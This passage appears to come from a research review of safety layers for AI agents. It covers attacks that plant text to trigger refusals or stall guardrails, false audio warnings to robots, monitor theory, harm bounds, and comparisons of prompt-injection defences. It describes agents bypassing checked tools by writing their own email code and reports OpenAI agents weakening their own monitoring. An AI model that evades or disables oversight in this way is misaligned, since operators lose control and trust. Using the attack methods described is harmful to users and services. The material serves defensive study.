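Some of those refusals only said that the system lacked information. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, tried to trigger safety refusals specifically. Across eight models, planting one text per question blocked 65 to 97 percent of questions on one dataset and 25 to 69 percent on two others. GPT-4 refused 79 percent on the first dataset and about 25 percent on the others. If the attacker knew how the search component worked, one text could block several related questions.

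A much simpler attack once worked on Claude. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic had published a test string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Anyone could trigger a refusal by putting the string in a document that Claude read. *Blocking Claude*, a site owner's post, describes adding the string to web pages so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read them. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, reports that someone left the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and every scheduled run that fetched the page failed. Anthropic had fixed the behaviour by May 2026.

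An attacker can also provoke caution to get something harmful through. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, malware hidden in packages of JavaScript code. Text in the sample provokes a safety refusal, so a language model scanning the package stops before it reaches the harmful part. If the scanning software treats the refusal as "no malware found", the package passes.

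The strictest-wins rule prevents this only if a refusal to scan counts as an unfinished check and holds the package. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) notes that the trick works on weak systems that rely first on a language model, but that fixed detection rules and checks on the program's behaviour still work. A commenter in *Where are the token level LLM kill switches*, an online discussion, proposes a distinct error code for runs stopped by a planted string. Whoever runs the scanner would then know something unexpected had happened and could use another model.

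### Tying up the guardrail

An attacker can also stop an agent by making its guardrail too slow. Some guardrails are language models that reason about each action before allowing it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text that made these models reason for far longer than usual. More capable guardrails reasoned for even longer, because they followed the planted text more faithfully.

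The obvious fix is a time limit on each check, but the designer then has to choose whether to block or allow the action when the limit expires. In a test with ten shopping tasks, the agent completed five without an attack. Under attack, with a 30-second limit that blocked the action on expiry, the guardrail blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. When the limit allowed the action on expiry, the agent completed six. In one of the six, it entered payment details and submitted a purchase after ten of the eleven checks had timed out.

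Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker succeeds in both cases. But a blocked purchase is the smaller loss, because the shopper can usually retry it. Ten tasks are too few to give a reliable completion rate, so the count of blocked actions is better evidence.

The damage can spread beyond the agent that read the planted text. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned check occupied it for more than 12 minutes. Other agents waited about two minutes, and the group completed 23 percent less work per hour. In a coding agent, text planted in a project's documentation raised the checking time for a typical task from about two minutes to 59 minutes. The text would slow every later session until someone removed it.

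### Stops that anyone can trigger

Some stop controls have to be open to everyone, because a person about to be hit by a robot arm shouldn't need a password to stop it. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, inserted false safety warnings into the transcript of what a simulated household robot heard. When the robot was instructed to treat audio as trustworthy, the five most effective warnings stopped it in 67.6 percent of trials, averaged over four models.

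Six other sets of instructions reduced the rate of stops to between 9.1 and 57.8 percent, but none solved the problem. Telling the models to distrust all audio cut the rate to 11.7 percent, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazards. The lowest rate, 9.1 percent, came from instructions to act only on three or more signals within five seconds, a condition that an attacker with a loudspeaker can easily meet. The models also seemed to treat several warnings from one attacker as independent confirmation.

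Counting only complete stops misses much of the disruption. Under attack, the model Qwen3-VL, which had been instructed to distrust audio, stopped completely in 10 percent of trials but failed to continue its task in 98 percent, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warning. Steinberg and Gal report that this failure rate was 31.5 percentage points higher than without an attack, which implies that the defensive instructions alone disrupted about two trials in three.

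Steinberg and Gal recommend, but did not test, identifying the speaker before the text reaches the model. This would block a stranger with a loudspeaker, but the robot would also ignore a bystander whose voice it doesn't recognize. A physical stop button, separate from the language model, would still let that bystander stop the robot. An attacker could press it too, but only by standing next to the robot.

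In July 2023, members of the protest group Safe Street Rebel used a low-tech version of the attack against driverless taxis in San Francisco. They put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars, and the cars stood still until someone took the cones off. The group opposed an expansion of both services, which California's utilities regulator approved the following month.

Stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained object on the bonnet, and a car that ignored cones might also ignore something that mattered. Protesters had to place a cone on each car in person, whereas one planted web page can stop every agent that reads it. The cone was also in plain view, and any passer-by could remove it.

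### Account lockout and the timing dilemma

Websites had a similar problem long before AI agents. A site that locks an account after five wrong passwords stops an attacker from guessing, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock the owner out. If only an administrator can unlock accounts, 5,000 wrong guesses can lock 1,000 people out of their accounts until staff unlock each one.

Security practice has moved from permanently locking accounts after a few failed logins towards delays and narrower restrictions. The 2017 edition of the *Digital Identity Guidelines*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, caps consecutive failed logins on one account at 100. It also lists ways to keep an attacker from reaching that cap to lock the owner out. A site can make people wait after each failure, with the wait increasing from, for example, 30 seconds up to an hour. It can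 require a test that distinguishes people from programs. It can also accept logins only from network addresses the owner has logged in from before, so that an attacker elsewhere can't use up the owner's attempts.

Delays work well against password guessing because it usually takes many attempts. At one guess an hour, an attacker gets 24 a day. But an attacker who has planted an instruction in an agent's memory may need only one attempt, which a delay only postpones.

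The length of a restriction therefore matters to two kinds of attacker, in opposite ways. Suppose each trigger costs the attacker c dollars and the restriction lasts T hours. Keeping the system restricted for a whole day costs

24c / T,

while an attacker who wants to get a harmful action through has to wait T hours after a warning. If a trigger costs $1 and the restriction lasts one hour, a day's stoppage costs $24, but the patient attacker waits only an hour. If it lasts ten days, the patient attacker has to wait ten days, but a day's stoppage costs 10 cents. A permanent restriction costs $1 once. The LoopHarness tests showed both ends of this dilemma, with a fading score that attackers could outwait and a latch that left no run free of blocked tasks.

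Having a person release the restriction doesn't remove the dilemma if the attacker can trigger the restriction again. If triggering it takes ten seconds and a reviewer needs ten minutes to release it, a single attacker can keep 60 reviewers busy. Changing T improves the defense against one attacker but weakens it against the other, so designers have to consider whom the restriction affects, what evidence can trigger it and how often one party can do so.

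### Restricting only the source

If a planted document causes a refusal, the system can set that document aside and answer from the others. This should often work against jamming, since Shafran and colleagues counted only questions that the system could answer without the planted document. With five retrieved documents, leaving out each one in turn takes at most five extra runs.

Such a retry lifts a restriction, so it needs its own limits. If the model refuses the user's question even without any documents, the system should keep the refusal. Otherwise the system would keep removing evidence until the model answered.

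The system also has to restrict the right source, which is the author of the text, as far as the system can identify one. If it blocks a whole website because of one visitor's comment, anyone can get the site blocked by leaving a comment. On the Wikipedia talk page, restricting only the author would have meant dropping one comment and reading the rest.

A narrower restriction could also make the choice that Zhou and colleagues describe less stark. When a check on a poisoned page times out, the system could block purchases on that page but let the agent leave and shop elsewhere. Their experiment applied the same default to every action, so it doesn't show how much a narrower one would help.

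### Limiting what can lock the system

In LoopHarness, only a violation that fixed rules can check sets the latch, and neither a task's stakes nor the reviewing model's uncertainty adds to the retained score. An attacker therefore can't build up a lasting restriction by submitting legitimate high-stakes work or requests that merely confuse the reviewer.

The reviewing model can still halt the agent, but Wu and colleagues count its verdict only if it has reviewed an attempted action and there is already either evidence of an attack or a completed irreversible action. A false alarm with neither cannot halt the run. However, ordinary work can meet the second condition, since sending an email is irreversible.

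In one of their tests, false alarms still stopped harmless work. The agent completed 96.9 percent of harmless target tasks with a separate reviewer, but 92.9 percent when the same model acted as both agent and reviewer. Attack success did not change. The agent failed 43 tasks that it had completed with the separate reviewer, and completed three that it had previously failed. In 42 of the 43 failures, the reviewer had halted the agent before it reached the task.

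Requiring evidence that can be checked against a rule makes mistakes less likely, but an outsider can break a rule on purpose to stop the agent. For example, someone might submit a task that falsely claims to come from a trusted sender. The system would be right to detect the forgery, but locking the agent in response would let the forger stop it. Rejecting the forged task is enough, and the latch is better reserved for cases where there are signs that the agent or its memory has been affected.

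### Limiting how often one party can trigger it

A limit on triggers, like a cap on reviews, must not let flagged requests through. Once a source reaches its limit, the system should keep refusing its flagged requests but stop sending them to reviewers or counting them towards a wider lock.

Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day and each account may submit at most five. An attacker with one account can use only 0.5 percent of the reviewers' capacity, but an attacker with 200 accounts can use all of it, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. A guardrail shared by several agents can similarly give each agent its own allowance of computing time, so that one long check can't hold up the others.

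### Measuring false alarms under attack

A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. Suppose a filter normally blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, and an attack that reaches a tenth of users makes it block 97 percent of theirs. If all users send the same number of harmless requests, the overall rate rises to 10.6 percent, and the affected users lose nearly all service.

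Developers can test for this by attacking their own safeguards at several levels of access, as Zhang and colleagues did. They need to report how many harmful requests the safeguard catches as well as how many false alarms it raises, because a defence could reduce false alarms just by weakening the safeguard. They also need to count delays, needless alerts and abandoned tasks, including those affecting other users of the system, and record how long normal service takes to return after the attack stops.

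## When a caution-only override limits harm

A safety layer that outsiders can trigger at will has drawbacks, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify them. How much it can prevent depends partly on what stopping a program can achieve. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens, so they can't enforce a rule that something good eventually happens.

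### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Suppose a rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The program reads a file, does a calculation and tries to send a message. The monitor has recorded the read, so it halts the program before the message is sent. This works because the program has followed the rule up to that point, and nothing it did after sending the message could undo the violation.

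Suppose the rule is that every customer who pays receives a service. After the step "pay", the customer has received nothing, but the next step might be "serve". Halting the program now would deny the customer the service, but if the monitor lets the program continue, it may stop by itself or do other things forever. The monitor can't establish at any step that the service will never come, and a halt couldn't deliver it anyway. The monitor can enforce only a weaker rule, that after a payment the program does nothing except serve that customer, which still allows the program to stop and keep the money.

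Schneider's general argument is that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, because only they meet three requirements. The monitor observes a single run of the program, so it must judge that run without comparing it to others. It has no information about what the program will do next, and the program might stop at any moment, so every partial run it allows must already be acceptable. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

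The monitor observes only one run of the program, so it can't enforce a precise rule against leaking secrets. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the program would have sent a different message if the secret had been different. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks messages that reveal nothing. This causes some false alarms even when the monitor applies the rule accurately.

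A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce every safety property. For example, it can't enforce a rule that no user waits more than 60 seconds, because the clock keeps running after the program stops. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting satisfies it because a halted program takes no more steps, but the user still gets no response.

Guards for AI agents usually block one action and let the agent try another. Schneider shows that adding this ability to a monitor that can halt a program does not let it enforce any more rules.

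### Holding actions back until they are acceptable

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that monitors can enforce more policies if they can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. In the payment example, such a monitor intercepts "pay" and holds it while the program continues as if the payment had gone through. If the program then produces "serve", the monitor releases both steps. If the program stops first, the monitor never releases the payment, so the customer keeps the money.

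An outside observer now sees every payment accompanied by its service, which a halting monitor could not ensure. The monitor still can't make the seller provide the service. It only prevents the payment from taking effect without the service, much as a database transaction prevents half of a change from taking effect.

The method works for rules that Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its partial runs do. An acceptable endless run therefore keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable, and the monitor can release the held actions there. For example, a rule might require any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds every action until the audit appears.

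A monitor might enforce the rule that every opened file must eventually be closed by holding a program's actions until all files are closed. This can block a program that obeys the rule. Suppose a program opens file 2 before closing file 1, file 3 before closing file 2, and so on forever. It closes every file eventually, but at least one file is always open after the first step, so the monitor would hold the program's actions forever.

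Some actions can't wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, let the program receive the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. It also can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have. AI agents take many actions that can't wait, because they deal with people and outside companies whose answers determine the next step.

A caution-only override can hold an action and release it later, as long as every other check must still permit the action. It cannot insert an action the agent never requested, because a monitor that can issue refunds, for example, can issue wrong ones.

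### Conditions for a limit on harm

Suppose a designer wants to promise that total harm will stay below some amount. Harm can come from actions that get through before the layer stops the system, from the stop itself, and from work that then goes undone. If at most n harmful actions get through, each causes at most h in damage, the stop causes at most s, and inaction costs at most r an hour for T hours, then

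total harm ≤ nh + s + rT.

With three actions of up to $5,000 each, $200 for the stop and eight hours of inaction at $50 an hour, the limit is $15,600. Each term stays small only under certain conditions.

To limit harm, a caution-only override needs complete mediation, which means it must cover every feasible route to the action it is meant to prevent. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) explains that a veto blocks only the route it governs. If a payment service refuses a transfer, for example, a maintenance tool or another account may still send it. The paper's method uses a list of routes to work out who can cause an action, but it doesn't guarantee that an analyst has found them all.

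Agents that can write code can create ways to act that the checks don't cover. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own function for sending email, bypassing the email tool that the checks cover. The paper distinguishes voluntary compliance, in which the agent asks for a verdict but could skip the request, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without passing the check. Only enforced compliance supports a guarantee. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker than either, because it makes violations less likely but doesn't block them.

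This distinction can be hard to apply to a real product. Kaptein and colleagues illustrate their framework with a system from Kyvvu, a company where two of them work. They present it as an example of checking before execution, but they say that agents call the checking service before each step, which leaves it unclear whether an agent could skip the call.

A check also fails if its rule covers the wrong fields. In a benchmark test in *The Same Zero*, a gate compared fields such as "recipient" with a list of approved recipients. The email tool named its field "recipients", so the gate never checked where an email was going, even though every email passed through it.

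A separate safety layer also achieves little if the agent can alter its rules, forge the inputs it accepts or switch it off. Wu, Wang and Zhang model a product from their own employer in which the ordinary route to an action needs five independently controlled parts to cooperate. A known route that involves replacing a certificate needs only three, so counting the parts on the ordinary route overstates the protection. In October 2026, OpenAI said that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

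The override layer has to detect the danger before the harm occurs. A program that reviews logs can discover that an agent emailed customer data to a stranger, but it can't recall the email. It can at best prevent the next one, so at least one leak still occurs.

Early checking is not enough if an attack looks the same as ordinary work. Wu and colleagues, who built LoopHarness, prove that if a monitor's observations have the same probability distribution during an attack as during harmless work, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. To catch 90 percent of such attacks, it would have to flag 90 percent of the matching harmless runs. A more capable monitor would do no better without different evidence, such as a reliable record of who requested each task.

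A count of violations, like a latch, has to survive a restart. Suppose a layer halts an agent after three violations, but a crash resets the count. An attacker who can crash the program after every second violation gets two more each time, so the total number of violations has no limit. LoopHarness prevents this by protecting the record of its counters, although it does not detect the deletion of log entries written since the latest checkpoint.

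A restriction shouldn't exist only as text in the agent's instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained them to remember better and added an outside monitor that can pause the session even if the model forgets a restriction.

To keep s small, the stop has to leave the system in a safe state, so it can't come after an agent has charged a customer but before the agent has created the order.

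The last term, rT, requires that inaction do no serious harm. A system in a stable state can still do harm by doing nothing. If a layer halts an agent that sends flood warnings, no job is left half done, but people downstream get no warning. The harm per hour may be close to zero for most of the year and enormous during a flood. A designer who wants to limit the total harm has to plan for the worst hours, not the average, or have another way to send the warnings.

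### The LoopHarness limit

For LoopHarness, Wu and colleagues prove a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the run. An agent works through N rounds, each of which can include several pieces of work. The theorem concerns unauthorised irreversible actions, such as payments or emails that the operator would not have approved. Their expected number is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ.

LoopHarness counts suspicious irreversible actions and halts the agent when the count reaches a budget, B. An action adds to the count if it breaks one of four fixed rules or is linked to evidence of an attack. The rules require that the action have a valid permission token, fall within the scope the operator set, come from a source entitled to request it, and be part of the agent's assignment. LoopHarness counts actions after the agent has carried them out, so some unauthorised ones can get through.

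The agent can take at most m irreversible actions in one round. LoopHarness tests the budget at least once per round, so no more than m such actions can occur between two tests.

Some unauthorised actions satisfy all four rules, and only a reviewing model or similar check can detect them. The symbol δ stands for the lowest probability that this review catches such an action in any round that contains one, whatever has happened before. If the review catches one, LoopHarness halts the agent.

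If B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the count can be at most 2 at the last budget test before a halt, because a count of 3 would already have stopped the agent. The agent can then take up to two more actions before the next test, so at most four rule-breaking actions (B + m − 1) get through.

For actions that satisfy the rules, each affected round has at least a 50 percent chance of ending in a halt. The expected number of such rounds, including the one that triggers the halt, is therefore at most 1/0.5 = 2. Each contains at most two irreversible actions, so the expected number of these actions is at most m/δ = 2/0.5 = 4. The total bound is 8, however many rounds the agent works.

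The budget sets a hard maximum on violations that fixed rules can detect. No model has to make a judgement, so the maximum holds even if the reviewing model helps the attacker. However, it holds only if every irreversible action passes through the gate and the violation count never goes down.

The limit on the remaining actions is an average, so a particular run can exceed it. The theorem also implies that, with these values, the chance of 12 or more such actions in a run is at most 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

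This part depends on δ, which Wu and colleagues assume rather than measure. If δ were 0.05, the limit on these actions would rise from 4 to 40 and the total to 44. If an attacker finds an action that the review never catches, δ is zero and the theorem gives no limit on such actions.

Wu and colleagues tested 18 variants of an attack that adapts to the defence. LoopHarness stopped 50.8 percent of attempts using the worst variant, or 39.2 percent when the agent's own model also did the reviewing. These figures make δ = 0.5 look reasonable but don't establish it, because they count all attempted attacks, not just unauthorised actions that satisfy the rules, and an attacker could use an untested variant. The main tests of ordinary hijacking attempts provide little evidence about the budget, because LoopHarness never had to count an action against it.

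An operator can move harm from the uncertain part to the certain part by writing tighter rules. If the rules allow payments to any registered vendor, an agent can pay one for a fake invoice, and only the review can catch it. Requiring every payment to match a purchase order would bring that action under the budget, but it would also stop legitimate payments whose paperwork is missing.

The theorem bounds the expected number of actions but not their size, so without a cap on each payment, the first one could empty the account. If each payment is capped at $5,000 and the expected number of payments is at most 8, the expected loss is at most $40,000.

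The latch limits how often an attacker gets another opportunity, but this proof doesn't depend on it. Suppose a warning arrives in round 10 of 1,000 and the attacker then waits. With the fading score from the earlier example, the gate reopens in round 12 and the risky task can go ahead in 989 of the remaining 990 rounds, while with the latch it can't go ahead in any of them. The budget would still stop the waiting attacker after at most four rule-breaking actions, but it would not close the gate to an attacker whose actions satisfy the rules.

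### Repeated runs without a budget

A layer that starts afresh in each run and never stops the series offers no such limit. If each run has an independent 5 percent chance of failure, as in the earlier example, at least one failure is more likely than not after 14 runs. The expected number of failures keeps growing, reaching 8 after 160 runs and 50 after 1,000.

Failures are rarely independent, but this changes the probability of at least one failure more than it changes the average number of failures. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker knows a trick that always works, and otherwise no attack works. The probability of at least one failure is then 5 percent, however many runs there are. But an attacker who knows the trick succeeds in every run, so the expected number of failures in 1,000 runs is still 50, the same as if each run had an independent 5 percent chance of failure.

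A budget is especially useful in that case. It can't reduce the 5 percent chance that the attacker knows the trick, but it stops the series after a few of the resulting actions if the fixed rules can detect them. A low failure rate per run doesn't limit how many failures can follow the first.

### Harm prevented and harm caused

A limit on harm is easy to achieve by permitting nothing, which satisfies every safety property. Kaptein and colleagues make the same point about a policy engine that blocks all tasks: it has no violations and produces no useful work. They therefore set the goal of maximising useful work while keeping expected violations within a risk budget. To decide whether a layer is worth having at all, a designer can compare the world with it and the world without it:

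net benefit = harm prevented − harm caused by interventions − harm caused by displaced use.

Displaced use is work that people move to another system because the layer interferes with it, as Hugging Face's investigators did after a refusal. Harm counts as prevented only if it would otherwise have happened, so blocking an attacker who then gets the same help from another model prevents no harm.

In this example, two layers have the same accuracy. Each handles a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and stops 80 of the harmful ones while raising about 10,000 false alarms. The costs in the table and the number of displaced jobs are invented.

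| | Payment agent | Chat filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 80 | 80 |
| Harms prevented | 80 | 8 |
| Value of harm prevented, at $5,000 each | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of 10,000 false alarms, at $5 each | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra harm from 500 displaced jobs, at $20 each | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Net benefit | $340,000 | −$20,000 |

The payment layer helps because money can leave only through this agent, so every transfer the layer stops prevents a loss. The chat filter does more harm than good because nine out of ten blocked attackers find the same answer elsewhere. The filter would break even if it prevented 12 harms, or 15 percent of the harmful requests it stops. A test of its detection and false-alarm rates would not show how many of its blocks prevent harm.

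The payment layer could also do more harm than good. Its average false alarm costs $5, but a single block that delayed an urgent medical payment might cause more than $340,000 of harm. If such cases are possible, the designer has to include them in the average or handle them through a different procedure. An attacker can also change the calculation by raising the number of false alarms far above 10,000.

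Whether an override limits harm is a separate question from whether it has a net benefit. A bank might accept a small average loss in return for a firm limit on the worst case, much as people buy insurance. A filter that puts no firm limit on harm may still be worth using if it prevents much more harm than it causes.

### A proved limit and a low measured rate

A test can record zero successful attacks because a mechanism blocks every attack of a certain kind, or because the model happened to behave well. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares a defence of each type on a small agent that can transfer money, send email, delete files and post comments.

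The structural defence requires a confirmation record before any high-risk action. The platform creates the record, and the model can't write to it. A further check restricts the action's details, for example by allowing only approved recipients. The behavioural defence consists of telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content and filtering certain keywords. The paper tested both on 30 malicious scenarios with 12 kinds of attack and on 20 harmless scenarios. It then tested them on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, with 576 combinations of task and attack for each defence.

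| Defence | Attack success, small agent | Harmless tasks completed, small agent | Attack success, AgentDojo banking | Tasks completed, AgentDojo banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 100% | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Structural | 0% | 100% | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Behavioural | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 87.7% |

On the small agent, both defences stopped all 360 attacks, but for different reasons. When the attacker knew how the defence worked, the model behind the structural defence proposed the malicious action in 57 percent of cases, and the gate blocked it every time. The model behind the behavioural defence proposed a malicious action in 23 percent of the standard attacks, but usually left out details such as the recipient, so the action couldn't run. It also left out such details when handling harmless requests, and completed none of them.

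That habit did not carry over to AgentDojo, where the behavioural defence let 11 attacks through and no longer reduced the number of tasks completed. It had let none through earlier, but nothing in the defence guaranteed that this result would hold in a different setting.

The structural defence let through three attacks, all password changes. Its rule checked recipients against an approved list, and a password change has no recipient. The guarantee still held for the actions the rule covered, but an attacker can choose other actions. On AgentDojo's travel, office and messaging tasks, the same defence did not clearly reduce attacks.

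The comparison is good evidence that a measured rate of zero can have different causes, but weaker evidence of how much better structural defences are. Yin, the paper's sole author, built the small agent and both defences. The difference between three and 11 successful attacks could be due to chance (two-sided p = 0.056). AgentDojo's scoring also missed 11 attacks that an audit of the agents' actions found, so low measured rates may understate how often attacks succeed.

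Even if the count of zero successful attacks is correct, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.8 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence when 360 independent attacks all fail. At that rate, an attacker would probably succeed at least once within about 85 attempts. The actual uncertainty is larger because the 360 attacks reused the same scenarios and a real attacker can invent new ones.

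A proof avoids this problem only while its assumptions hold. *The Same Zero* describes another confirmation system that stopped every attack when its records were genuine, but let 8.8 percent of attacks succeed when attackers forged 10 percent of the confirmations. The proof for such a system does not show how hard forgery is, so someone has to test that separately.

Once there is a proof that the budget limits rule-breaking actions, it is therefore more useful to test the proof's assumptions than to block another thousand attacks at the LoopHarness gate, which would add little to the proof. Tests could search for an irreversible action that avoids the gate or a restart that lowers the count, because the proof would not apply if either existed.
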